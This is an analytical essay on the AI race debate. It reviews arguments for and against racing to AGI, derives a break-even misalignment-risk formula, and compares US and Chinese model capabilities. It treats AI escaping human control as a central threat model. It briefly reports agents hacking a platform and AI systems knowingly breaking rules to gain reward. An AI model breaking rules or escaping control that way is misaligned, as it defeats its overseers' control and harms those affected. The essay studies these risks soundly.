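# Racing or slowing down: weighing the risk of misaligned AI against the risk that a rival builds advanced AI first

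## The argument that a rival's progress justifies racing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, have all said they expect AGI or something close to it soon. Many people inside and outside those companies accept that such a system could escape human control. Many of them still want their own country or company to build it quickly, because they fear who would build it otherwise. This is the race argument, and it strongly influences American debate about AI.

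The argument always involves a rival, another state or company that could build advanced AI first. Usually the home side is the United States and the rival is China. A developer's lead is how far it is ahead of its nearest rival, measured in months of progress. Racing means putting speed ahead of safety to build advanced AI before the rival does. Slowing alone means giving up speed for safety without a promise that rivals will do the same, and conditional slowing means slowing only if rivals verifiably slow too. A developer that is ahead can also spend its lead, which means using the time it has gained for safety work before the next step in capability.

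The main reason for caution is that an AI may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Misalignment risk is the probability that an advanced AI is misaligned and humans permanently lose control.

### Four outcomes

If we assume for simplicity that one side is clearly the first to build advanced AI, most of what matters depends on which side it is and whether humans control the AI.

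| | Humans keep control of the AI | Humans lose control of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The home side builds it first | The home side holds the power the AI confers | Nobody holds that power |
| The rival builds it first | The rival holds the power the AI confers | Nobody holds that power |

The two cells in the right-hand column are nearly the same because, once an AI has escaped its makers, it matters very little which laboratory built it. The home side therefore gains from winning the race only because of the left-hand column, where the AI stays under its makers' control.

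Racing makes the home side more likely to build advanced AI first. If moving faster makes AI less safe, racing also makes misalignment more likely. Slowing down unilaterally has the opposite effects. The choice therefore depends on the size of these effects and on how bad it would be for a rival to build aligned AI first (the bottom-left cell) compared with losing control of AI (the right-hand column). Someone who thinks a rival's victory would be about as bad as losing control altogether will accept much more extra misalignment risk to prevent it than someone who thinks it would be bad but survivable.

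The table is crude. It has no cell for a tie or for a war that breaks out before either side finishes. Human control of AI also doesn't guarantee that those humans will behave well, since a small group inside the home country could use a perfectly obedient AI to seize power there.

### The premises

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing, but their paper *Against racing to AGI* carefully states the case for it. They say that an actor races when its decisions about AI are driven mainly by the goal of reaching AGI before others. Such an actor prioritizes avoiding rules or self-imposed limits that would slow its own frontier development, and trying to slow its competitors'. They identify four premises behind the case for racing.

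The argument for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon. If it were many decades away, there would be little reason to hurry. Kannegieter (2024) challenged this premise, objecting that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had based his forecast of AGI by 2027 on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The objection is less persuasive now. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that estimates of the time until AGI have fallen quickly in recent years and that many people now expect it within a decade. The leading opponents of racing mostly do not dispute this premise.

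The argument also requires AGI to give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological advantage large enough to dominate all others. The reasoning is that AGI can automate most or all work, that large numbers of AGI systems working together speed up science and the economy, and that a country far ahead in both can turn that lead into military superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that without this premise there is no race in the proper sense, because a race needs a finish line. Countries compete over economic growth, for example, but that competition has no point at which one country has won. Without a decisive advantage at stake, the loser of an AI contest could also catch up later.

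The argument also requires that it matter a great deal who holds the advantage. The usual fear is that an authoritarian state would use it to rule the world permanently and entrench total control of its own population. Even a milder rival with that much power would be a grave threat to national security. This is an argument from national self-interest, and most governments would act on that basis. The moral version also requires that the home country's victory be much better for the world as a whole.

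Finally, the argument holds only if the rival is already racing or is likely to start. If nobody else is hurrying, the home side has no urgent need to hurry.

Supporters of racing who worry about misalignment usually make further claims. One is that aligned AGI would bring enormous benefits, such as cures for diseases and fast economic growth, so it is better to have it sooner. Another, which matters most, is that safety research depends on progress at the frontier, because researchers need powerful systems to study and may need them to do some of the research. If this is right, a slowdown would delay safety research as well as the danger. A third claim is that there could be an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems automate AI research and each generation quickly produces a better one. If that happens, a small lead could become huge in a short time.

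Together, the premises produce a prisoner's dilemma, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate with made-up payoffs. If neither side races, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

### Supporters who disagree about the risk

Some supporters of racing don't believe in misalignment, but others take it very seriously and support racing partly because of it.

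In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He describes AI as mathematics and code that people own and control, and writes that "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals". On this view there is no risk of misaligned AI to weigh, and the only open question is who builds advanced AI first. At the end of the essay, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, Andreessen writes that the "single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". He wants the West to pursue AI with maximum force and speed. The argument also has political force. Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*, reports his remark that talks in Washington change once somebody brings up China.

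If Andreessen is right that AI will not take over, the rest of his case for racing needs few further assumptions. But his reason for dismissing takeover, that AI is not alive, is weak. A heat-seeking missile is not alive either, and it still chases its target. The risk depends on whether a system steers towards some result and keeps doing so when people try to stop it. Andreessen also asks what testable hypothesis the people worried about takeover have, which was a fair question in 2023 but is easier to answer now. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations that OpenAI and the evaluation group METR published in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Such rule-breaking is far from taking over the world, but it counts against the claim that only living things can do anything of the sort.

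Aschenbrenner (2024) describes reliable control of AI much smarter than humans as an "unsolved technical problem". He believes people can solve it, but thinks things could easily go badly wrong during a rapid intelligence explosion and that failure could be catastrophic. He still wants the United States to win the race, and he gives his reasons in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*.

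Much of the chapter argues that superintelligence would give the country that leads in it a decisive military advantage. It would supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years over an Iraqi army of similar size. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough in a fast intelligence explosion. He thinks China could compete by building power plants and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing the key algorithms from poorly secured American laboratories. He also thinks a dictator with superintelligence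 could make his rule permanent, because robotic police and soldiers would not mutiny and near-perfect lie detection would find every dissenter.

Aschenbrenner adds to the conventional hawkish case by arguing that misalignment risk is itself a reason to want to be well ahead. In his view, the United States may need to stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or turn a large fraction of its computing power over to alignment research, and it can do so only if nobody is close behind. A healthy lead of, say, two years would give it time for this and "the ability to 'cash in' parts of the lead" for safety. If the lead were only two months, there would be "no margin at all for safety", and both sides would rush through the most dangerous period without stopping.

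He considers the obvious alternative, a treaty, fanciful. If a government takes AI seriously enough to fear losing control of it, he argues, it will also see that falling months behind could mean staying behind for ever. Each side would be tempted to break out with a secret crash programme and would fear that the other was about to do so. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, when both superpowers kept thousands of warheads and a cheat could have gained little by building a few more. He would instead offer China a deal later, once an American victory is clear to everyone. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, and in return China would accept a regime of safety norms and nonproliferation.

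The plan requires the country to hurry through years in which its systems are growing more dangerous so that it can pause when the danger is greatest. This works only if the lead lasts until then and whoever is in charge chooses to use it to pause. He also asks for better security at the laboratories, which would lengthen the American lead without making anyone build faster. A person who rejects the rest of his argument could still want that.

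Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a coalition version of the argument in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, though by 2026 he was calling for a slower pace. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark quotes the central passage at length in his reply, *The Hopium Wars*. Amodei wants a group of democracies to take a clear lead in powerful AI, even if the lead doesn't last. To get it, they would protect the supply chain they depend on, scale up fast, and stop their adversaries from getting chips and chip-making equipment, or at least slow them down. The coalition would combine military superiority with an offer to share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in exchange for their support, until even its worst adversaries found it better to accept the offer than to fight. At best, he writes, the result could be an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies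 keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union fell.

Aschenbrenner wants the lead chiefly as room for safety work and as leverage for a settlement, whereas this passage treats it as a means of building a political order. A temporary advantage is enough for that, because the coalition needs it only until it has brought the others in. But the plan has the same weakness, since "scaling quickly" is one of its steps and the passage does not explain how the coalition would keep control of what it scales.

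By the time the idea reached official American policy, winning had become the goal itself. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote its central claim that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". In September 2026 President Trump declared, in a remark quoted by Rendall and colleagues, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Aschenbrenner wanted a lead so that it would be possible to stop, but a government that treats winning as the goal has no obvious point at which it would do so.

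### The case against

Tegmark calls Amodei's strategy a delusion. He grants that AGI is probably coming. His argument is compatible with the claim that a controlled superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else, but he thinks nobody will own one, because humanity is closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but he calls this a suicide race, in which "both parties lose massively if either one crosses the finish line". He also argues that the West's pursuit of this strategy would itself virtually guarantee that China races as well and that both cut corners.

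His alternative is tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals, such as discovering drugs or driving cars. Countries would let companies build as much of it as they liked, subject to national safety standards. AGI would not be allowed until its makers could offer a quantitative safety guarantee, like the maximum failure rate that regulators set for jet engines (currently below 0.0001% per hour). Each country would adopt such standards out of self-interest, as it already does for medicines and aircraft, and international agreement could follow.

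A supporter of racing has two reasonable replies. First, Tegmark bases his claim that nobody will solve control in time on his knowledge of the field, but other people who know the field think the odds are better. Racing would be suicidal if the risk of misalignment were 95%, but some governments would accept a risk of 5%. Second, national standards based on self-interest will restrain China only if its leaders also believe that AGI is uncontrollable. If they thought they could keep control, they would see American restraint as an opportunity. Tegmark's plan has the advantage of not requiring the two governments to trust each other, but it does require both to roughly share his estimate of the risk.

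Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of racing. The first is that the United States might lose, since at most one country can win. By itself, this is a poor argument for slowing down, because a country that might lose has reason to race harder. It works only together with their other claim, that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If that is right, the United States could start a race that it might lose and did not need to enter.

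The second danger is war. A race hastens the automation of warfare and leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis. It also makes the balance of power hard to judge, because AI capability can't be counted like missiles, and two states might go to war with each believing it would win. A state that saw its rival gaining a permanent lead might strike first. The paper acknowledges that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that China and the United States would hesitate to attack each other's data centres when both have nuclear weapons. But states have accepted such risks before, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, and a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan.

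Supporters of racing can't easily dismiss this objection, because Aschenbrenner agrees with much of it. He expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous" at least initially, and he proposes offering China a deal partly to prevent a last-ditch attack. He can answer that the danger comes from the power of the technology as well as the race. If America held back and China came close to superintelligence on its own, Washington would be tempted to strike.

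Rendall and colleagues consider the third danger, losing control, potentially far worse. A race shortens the time for work on alignment and draws people and money away from it. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. When several actors disagree about what is safe, the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for all. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then impose its terms on China without unacceptable losses. The plan also assumes that Washington would care about a safety regime once it could build one, but in their judgement the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator inside the United States.

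A supporter might say that an American government indifferent to safety would be just as indifferent in second place. That is true, but a supporter who says so has given up the claim that the lead makes the world safer and is arguing instead that America should hold the power. Supporters and opponents of racing should both be able to accept the paper's proposal that states share what they learn about alignment. No state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has reason to share this knowledge, much as the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

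Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede the most to supporters of racing. They initially accept all four premises and argue that racing still looks bad. Besides misalignment, they consider deliberate misuse of an obedient AGI, preventive war, accumulated disruptions that end in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do exactly what they were told. Solving alignment would leave these other dangers in place. Many of the remedies are political, and faster technological progress does not make laws, treaties and institutions develop faster.

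They also answer the claim that safety research needs frontier progress. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it, so they get less safety work done at every level of capability. Much of that work consists of tests for dangerous behaviour. A failed test is useful only to a developer who is able to stop, and racing makes stopping very hard. The natural reply is Aschenbrenner's argument that a developer can hurry through the harmless generations and save the time for the dangerous ones. That works only if the developer recognises the dangerous ones when they come and still has a lead.

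Only after this do they question the premises, doubting that the winner would gain a decisive advantage and denying that the rival is certain to race whatever the home side does. Racing can convince an opponent that it must race too. They track the effect of each step on the payoffs:

| Payoff to one side | The racing view | After counting the added risks | After doubting the decisive advantage | After adding cooperation and deterrence |
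|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are illustrative, and only their order is meaningful. Counting the added risks makes a mutual race worse, but racing still beats holding back whatever the other side does. Doubting the decisive advantage removes the gain from racing against a rival who holds back, but racing is still never the worse choice. The game changes only in the last column, where it becomes a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each side then does best by holding back if it expects the other to, and by racing if it doesn't. If the numbers are taken at face value, holding back is better when the chance that the rival will also hold back exceeds one in three.

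The argument against racing therefore depends mainly on the claim that cooperation is valuable and available. Aschenbrenner denies this when he says that breaking out of a treaty would be too tempting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede a good deal by taking no position on whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race no matter what. They think no real opponent fits that description, but a supporter of racing will say that China comes close enough.

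But the numbers also contain an assumption that favours racing, as the paper acknowledges. In every column, holding back while the rival races is the worst outcome, worse than a mutual race. If a mutual race carried a high enough chance of human extinction, that order would flip, and a country would do better to hold back even if its rival were certain to race. Supporters of racing could then no longer justify it by pointing to China's behaviour. They would have to show that the misalignment risk in a race is low enough, or a Chinese victory bad enough, to make racing worth the risk.

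## Calculating how high misalignment risk must be before slowing alone is better

The break-even risk is the misalignment risk under racing at which racing and slowing alone have equally good expected outcomes for the home side. If the risk is higher than this, slowing alone is better. The break-even risk can be found with simple algebra. The inputs used here are illustrative assumptions, not estimates, and the purpose is to find out which ones matter most.

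*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that racing is justified only if the United States ends up better off than it would under some other strategy, which is not the same as ending up ahead of China.

### The inputs

Suppose either the home side or the rival builds advanced AI first, and this settles the outcome. A safe home win, in which the home side builds the AI and keeps control of it, has a value of 1. Losing control has a value of 0, whichever side built the AI. A safe rival win has a value of v, which most people would put between 0 and 1.

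Someone who sets v at 0.3 is indifferent between a guaranteed safe win by the rival and a gamble with a 30% chance of a safe home win and a 70% chance of losing control. So v depends on how bad losing control would be as well as on how bad the rival is. Someone who thinks human extinction is far worse than any government could be will set v close to 1, even if they detest the rival's government.

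| Input | Meaning | Base case |
|---|---|---|
| qR | Chance that the home side builds first if it races | 0.9 |
| qS | Chance that the home side builds first if it slows alone | 0.6 |
| m | Home side's misalignment risk if it races and builds first | To be compared with the break-even risk |
| k | Fraction of that risk that remains if the home side slows | 0.5 |
| r | Rival's misalignment risk if it builds first | 0.3 |
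| v | Value of a safe rival win | 0.3 |

The premises that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identified affect these inputs. If AGI doesn't give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, a rival's victory harms the home side less, so v is closer to 1. If no rival is racing, the home side can slow down without losing much of its chance of winning, so qS is close to qR.

### Deriving the break-even risk

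The rival might lose control of its AI too, so its victory is worth less than v on average. It keeps control with probability 1 − r, which makes the expected value of a rival win:

w = (1 − r)v

In the base case, w is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21.

If the home side races, it builds first with probability qR and then keeps control with probability 1 − m. Otherwise the rival builds first, which is worth w. The expected value of racing is therefore:

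qR(1 − m) + (1 − qR)w

Slowing changes the chance of building first to qS and the home side's risk to km. The expected value of slowing alone is:

qS(1 − km) + (1 − qS)w

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the advantage of racing:

(qR − qS)(1 − w) − m(qR − k qS)

The first part of this expression is the benefit of racing. It multiplies the extra chance of building first by the difference between a safe home win and a rival win. The second part is the cost, which is the extra chance that the home side builds an AI and loses control of it. Racing and slowing are equally good when the two parts are equal, and solving for m gives the break-even risk:

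m* = (qR − qS)(1 − w) / (qR − k qS)

In the base case, the threshold is (0.3 × 0.79) / 0.6 = 0.395, or about 40%. With these inputs, a country should race if it thinks its misalignment risk under racing is 30%, and slow down alone if it thinks the risk is 50%. Someone who is unsure about the risk can use their average estimate, because both expected values change in proportion to m.

That doesn't make a 40% risk acceptable. At the break-even point, both courses are very dangerous:

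| Outcome when m is 39.5% | Racing | Slowing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Safe home win | 54% | 48% |
| Safe rival win | 7% | 28% |
| Loss of control | 39% | 24% |

Racing makes losing control 15 percentage points more likely. It is still as good as slowing alone only because the person in the base case dislikes a rival victory enough to accept the extra danger.

### How the answer depends on each input

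The break-even risk moves a long way when a single input changes and the others stay at their base values:

| Change from the base case | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| v = 0.8 (a safe rival win is much less bad) | 22% |
| qS = 0.8 (slowing costs little of the lead) | 16% |
| qS = 0.3 (slowing costs most of the lead) | 63% |
| k = 0.2 (slowing removes most of the risk) | 30% |
| k = 0.9 (slowing removes little of the risk) | 66% |
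| k = 1 (slowing removes none of the risk) | 79% |

None of these changes is far-fetched, yet together they raise the threshold from 16% to 79%. Even among people who agree on how dangerous AI is, much of the disagreement about racing could come from different assumptions about the downsides and benefits of slowing down.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by qR shows that, apart from k and w, the break-even risk depends only on the ratio of qS to qR, which is the fraction of its chance of building first that the home side keeps if it slows. In the base case, that fraction is two thirds. A country whose chance would fall from 45% to 30% therefore has the same break-even risk as one whose chance would fall from 90% to 60%.

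The effect of the rival's misalignment risk, r, is harder to judge because it depends on v. The next table varies r for three people who value a safe rival win differently.

| Rival's misalignment risk | Break-even risk if v = 0.8 | Break-even risk if v = 0.3 | Break-even risk if v = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 36% | 98% |
| 30% | 22% | 40% | 85% |
| 60% | 34% | 44% | 70% |
| 80% | 42% | 47% | 60% |

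A reckless rival strengthens the case for racing in the first two columns, because its victory is more likely to end in loss of control. The effect is small when v is 0.3, since a person with that value already considers a rival victory a poor outcome and loss of control would make it only a little worse. When v is 0.8, the same change in r moves the break-even risk by 30 percentage points, because this person's main objection to a rival victory is that the rival might be careless.

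So among people who would prefer a safe rival victory to losing control of AI, the rival's caution matters more to those who object less to its values. Someone who thinks Chinese rule would be tolerable has to form a view about how careful Chinese developers would be, while someone who thinks it would be nearly as bad as extinction can mostly ignore the question.

### Limiting cases

If slowing doesn't shorten the lead, qS equals qR and the break-even risk falls to zero. Any misalignment risk is then a reason to slow, as long as slowing reduces it. A country with a large and secure lead might be close to this position. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, America has a tenfold advantage in computing power, equivalent to a lead of one to two years. If that is right, a delay of a few months for safety work might hardly change the chance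 that a rival builds advanced AI first.

If slowing doesn't make the home side's AI any safer, k is 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − w, so the amount of lead the home side gives up no longer matters. Racing is then better whenever a home victory has a higher expected value than a rival victory, which in the base case is true until the home side's risk reaches 79%. If slowing made the home side's AI more dangerous, the threshold would be even higher.

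Even if slowing removed all of the home side's risk (k = 0), the break-even risk would be 26% in the base case. Below that, the home side would still do better to race, because slowing gives the rival a larger chance to build first and the rival brings its own risk.

Some people think a rival's victory would be worse than losing control, perhaps because they expect it to involve permanent tyranny and great suffering, so for them v is below 0. When v is −1, the break-even risk is 85%, and when v is below about −1.4 it exceeds 100%, so no misalignment risk could justify slowing alone. The effect of the rival's caution also reverses (see the right-hand column of the last table). A careful rival is now worse than a reckless one, because it is less likely to lose control of its AI and so more likely to bring about the worst outcome. Few advocates of racing say this openly, but it follows from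 putting v below 0, and anyone unwilling to accept it should probably put v above 0.

### How people with the same risk estimate can disagree

Suppose two officials both put the misalignment risk under racing at 30% and accept the base-case figures for everything except v. The first sets v at 0.3, which gives racing an expected value of 0.65 and slowing alone 0.59, so racing is better. The second sets v at 0.8, which gives racing 0.69 and slowing alone 0.73, so slowing alone is better. The two officials should choose differently even though they agree on every fact about AI and the rival's competence.

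A third official might share the first one's dislike of the rival but think that slowing would lower the chance of building first only to 80%. The break-even risk is then 16%, so the third official should slow. The first and third officials disagree about facts, and better evidence about the lead could resolve that. Such evidence probably couldn't resolve the disagreement over v, because v depends partly on a judgement about what makes a future worth having.

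We therefore can't infer someone's estimate of misalignment risk from whether they support racing. A supporter can think the risk is higher than an opponent does, and both can be rational.

### Comparing published arguments with the formula

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes a post by Hunter Ash, who argues that restraint makes no sense unless the risk of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash assumes that a country holding back would be unable to respond if the other side went ahead, which amounts to setting qS at 0. The break-even risk in the base case is then 79%, so his claim follows from his assumption. With the base-case figure for qS, the break-even risk is above 50% only if v is below 0, meaning that a rival victory is worse than losing control. Otherwise, his argument requires a slowdown that is close to surrender or achieves very little.

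*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* itself reaches a much lower figure. It gives a value of 0 to a world where nobody builds superintelligence. A country that builds while its rival holds back then breaks even when the risk of doom is 1 / (1 + D), where D is the harm of doom divided by the benefit of winning. If D is 9, the threshold is 10%, and if D is 99, it is 1%.

The arithmetic is right, but it gives the threshold for preferring a mutual pause, in which nobody builds superintelligence, to building alone. A country that used the 10% threshold to decide whether to slow alone would be comparing racing with an outcome it can't bring about by itself, since its rival may well build superintelligence anyway. The essay is explicitly about an agreement, though readers could easily miss the difference. Most of the gap between the essay's figure and Ash's comes from comparing building with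 different alternatives.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider a country that pauses while its rival keeps racing. They assume that a racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and that a pausing country has none, so k is 0. They defend the 15% with surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of such a catastrophe. Those surveys are consistent with many other figures, but 15% isn't unreasonable for an illustration.

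In the winner-takes-all version of their model with little uncertainty about the technology, two evenly matched countries each have a 50% chance of winning if both race. Pausing alone cuts a country's chance to 18%, so their equations imply that it should pause only if losing control is about nine times as bad as winning is good (v of about 0.9). If a country is far enough ahead to have a 90% chance of winning a race, pausing alone cuts that chance to 67%. It should then pause if losing control is roughly as bad as winning is good (v of about 0.5).

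With either set of inputs, the break-even formula gives 15%, the risk that Roussel and colleagues assumed, so the two calculations agree. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a pausing country is perfectly safe. If pausing only halved the leading country's risk, its break-even risk would rise to 24%, and at the assumed 15% it would do better to race.

An article published by Lawfare compares the AI race to a footrace that the runners could jointly agree to cancel. It argues that if the United States and China are at rough parity, each must take seriously the possibility of losing, which makes racing less attractive. This is a good reason to prefer a joint cancellation, but it doesn't help the case for slowing alone. A country that pauses alone gives up more of its chance of winning when the race is level than when it leads. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, it keeps just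 over a third of that chance if the race is level and about three quarters if it leads.

Other published arguments differ mainly in how much safety they expect from slowing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and about 40% when a government caps the risk that each company may run. Gan takes these figures from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, and treats them as illustrative. They imply a k of about 0.53. With the other inputs at their base values, the break-even risk is 41%, so a country facing a 75% risk should clearly slow. Racing would be better at that level of risk only if v were below about −0.6.

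Gan also considers a lower misalignment risk of 25%. If slowing reduced this risk by the same proportion, racing would be better in the base case, because 25% is below the break-even risk of 41%. But if slowing left the home side with an 80% chance of building first, the break-even risk would fall to 17% and slowing would be better. The better choice at 25% therefore depends on how much of its lead the home side would lose by slowing, which hardly matters when the risk is as high as 75%.

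Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the much bleaker conclusion that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on whether rational competitors race. Tan argues that because both sides suffer if either loses control, the catastrophe lowers the payoffs from deploying first and from waiting by the same amount, so it cancels out. In what Tan calls a "suicide region", competitors deploy even when they expect the result to be bad for them.

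The break-even formula gives the same result if slowing adds no safety and the rival's risk always equals the home side's. The chance of keeping control is then the same whatever the home side does and whoever wins. It multiplies the value of racing and the value of slowing equally, so a country that prefers its own victory should race at any risk below 100%. A worse catastrophe would bring v closer to 1, but the country would still race as long as v stayed below 1.

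However, a catastrophe that harms both sides cancels out only if the home side's choice has no effect on the probability of disaster. If slowing halves the home side's risk and the rival's risk still equals the home side's risk under racing, the break-even risk is 41% with the other inputs at their base values. Tan has in mind a race that is already under way against an accelerating opponent, and at a late enough stage the home side's choice might have almost no effect. That is much less plausible for a leading country that still has time to do safety work.

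### Common mistakes

If the home side slows alone, the rival may still build advanced AI first and lose control of it. People who favour slowing often leave out this risk when they argue that a 10% chance of losing control is intolerable and that their country should therefore hold back. In the base case, racing at a 10% risk gives a total chance of losing control of 12%, counting the rival's risk. Slowing halves the home side's own risk but raises the total to 15%, because it gives a more dangerous rival a better chance of building first. Slowing lowers the total only if the home side's risk under racing is above 15%. That is also the break-even risk for someone with a v of 1, who wants only to avoid losing control and doesn't care which country wins.

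Gan finds a similar effect in a more detailed model. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe, but raises the global chance if the follower is racing. The ceiling delays the leader late in the process, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability. In the same model, though, a 12-month unilateral pause with continued safety research cuts the global risk from 80% to 29%. So whether slowing alone greatly reduces the total risk or increases it may depend on the kind of slowdown and its timing.

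These results and the break-even formula both depend on the strong assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. When Gan drops this assumption, the risk under a 24-month mutual pause rises from 7% to 79%, because the follower goes on to complete its own dangerous development. If a losing country could still build a misaligned AI later, finishing first would protect the home side less than the formula implies.

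Supporters of racing tend to make a different mistake by assuming that the rival is certain to win if the home side slows. The home side's extra care then has no value, because the home side never builds the AI. For someone who sets v at 0.8, this assumption raises the break-even risk from 22% to 44%, so if they estimate the risk at 30%, they would race when they should slow. Assuming that racing guarantees victory also favours racing, but less strongly. Raising qR from 0.9 to 1 moves the break-even risk in the base case from 40% to 45%.

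Changing one input at a time, as in the tables, can also mislead, because the inputs are connected. The home side's misalignment risk and the rival's both depend on how hard it is to align AI, so someone who raises m after reading a worrying result should usually raise r as well. Suppose that v is 0.8. The break-even risk is 22% if the rival's risk is fixed at 30%, 17% if the rival's risk always equals the home side's under racing, and 50% if it is always twice the home side's. The answer therefore depends on how much more dangerous the rival is than the home side would be in a race, not only on whether the rival is dangerous.

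A longer slowdown leaves more time for safety work, which lowers k, but it also gives the rival more time to catch up, which lowers qS. Suppose a short slowdown would leave qS at 0.8 and k at 0.7, while a long one would leave qS at 0.4 and k at 0.3. With v and r at their base values, the break-even risk is 23% for the short slowdown and 51% for the long one. For a country facing a 30% risk, the short slowdown would therefore be the best option, followed by racing and then the long slowdown. The rival may also speed up or slow down in response, which would change both qS and r.

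## Measuring the lead and what slowing down buys

Whether slowing down is worthwhile depends on how much of its lead the home side would lose and how much misalignment risk it would remove. These determine qS and k in the break-even formula. Researchers measure the lead regularly and broadly agree about its size. The effect of a delay on safety is much harder to establish, and most claims about it are judgements.

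### The gap between Chinese and American models

The usual way to measure the lead in months is to find when American models first reached the level of the best Chinese model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. It evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April (CAISI, 2026), and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers another Chinese model, released in June. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has compared models' hacking skills, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a newer Epoch result on the same skills in *The Epoch Brief* in late October.

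| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models, general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, general ability | About 6 months (4 on hacking) |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and the best closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
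| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Mantell and Stewart | Open-weight and closed models in October 2026, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The last three rows show the lag of open-weight models, which is not the same as China's lag. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that training produces. People often treat the two lags as the same because most leading Chinese developers publish their weights and most leading American ones don't. But if a Chinese company kept a better model to itself, China would be closer to the frontier than open-weight models are. If the best open-weight model were American, China could be further behind than open-weight models are.

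Epoch's seven-month estimate of China's lag is an average since 2023, while its four-month estimate for open-weight models covers only 2026. CAISI thinks the best open-weight model in June was probably GLM-5.2, which is Chinese. When the best open-weight model is Chinese, China can't be further behind than open-weight models are. So on Epoch's index, China's lag in 2026 may have been closer to four months than seven.

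CAISI's method comes from educational testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI fitted this formula to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, weighting five domains equally. On the resulting scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are roughly 14 times DeepSeek's, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek has an even chance.

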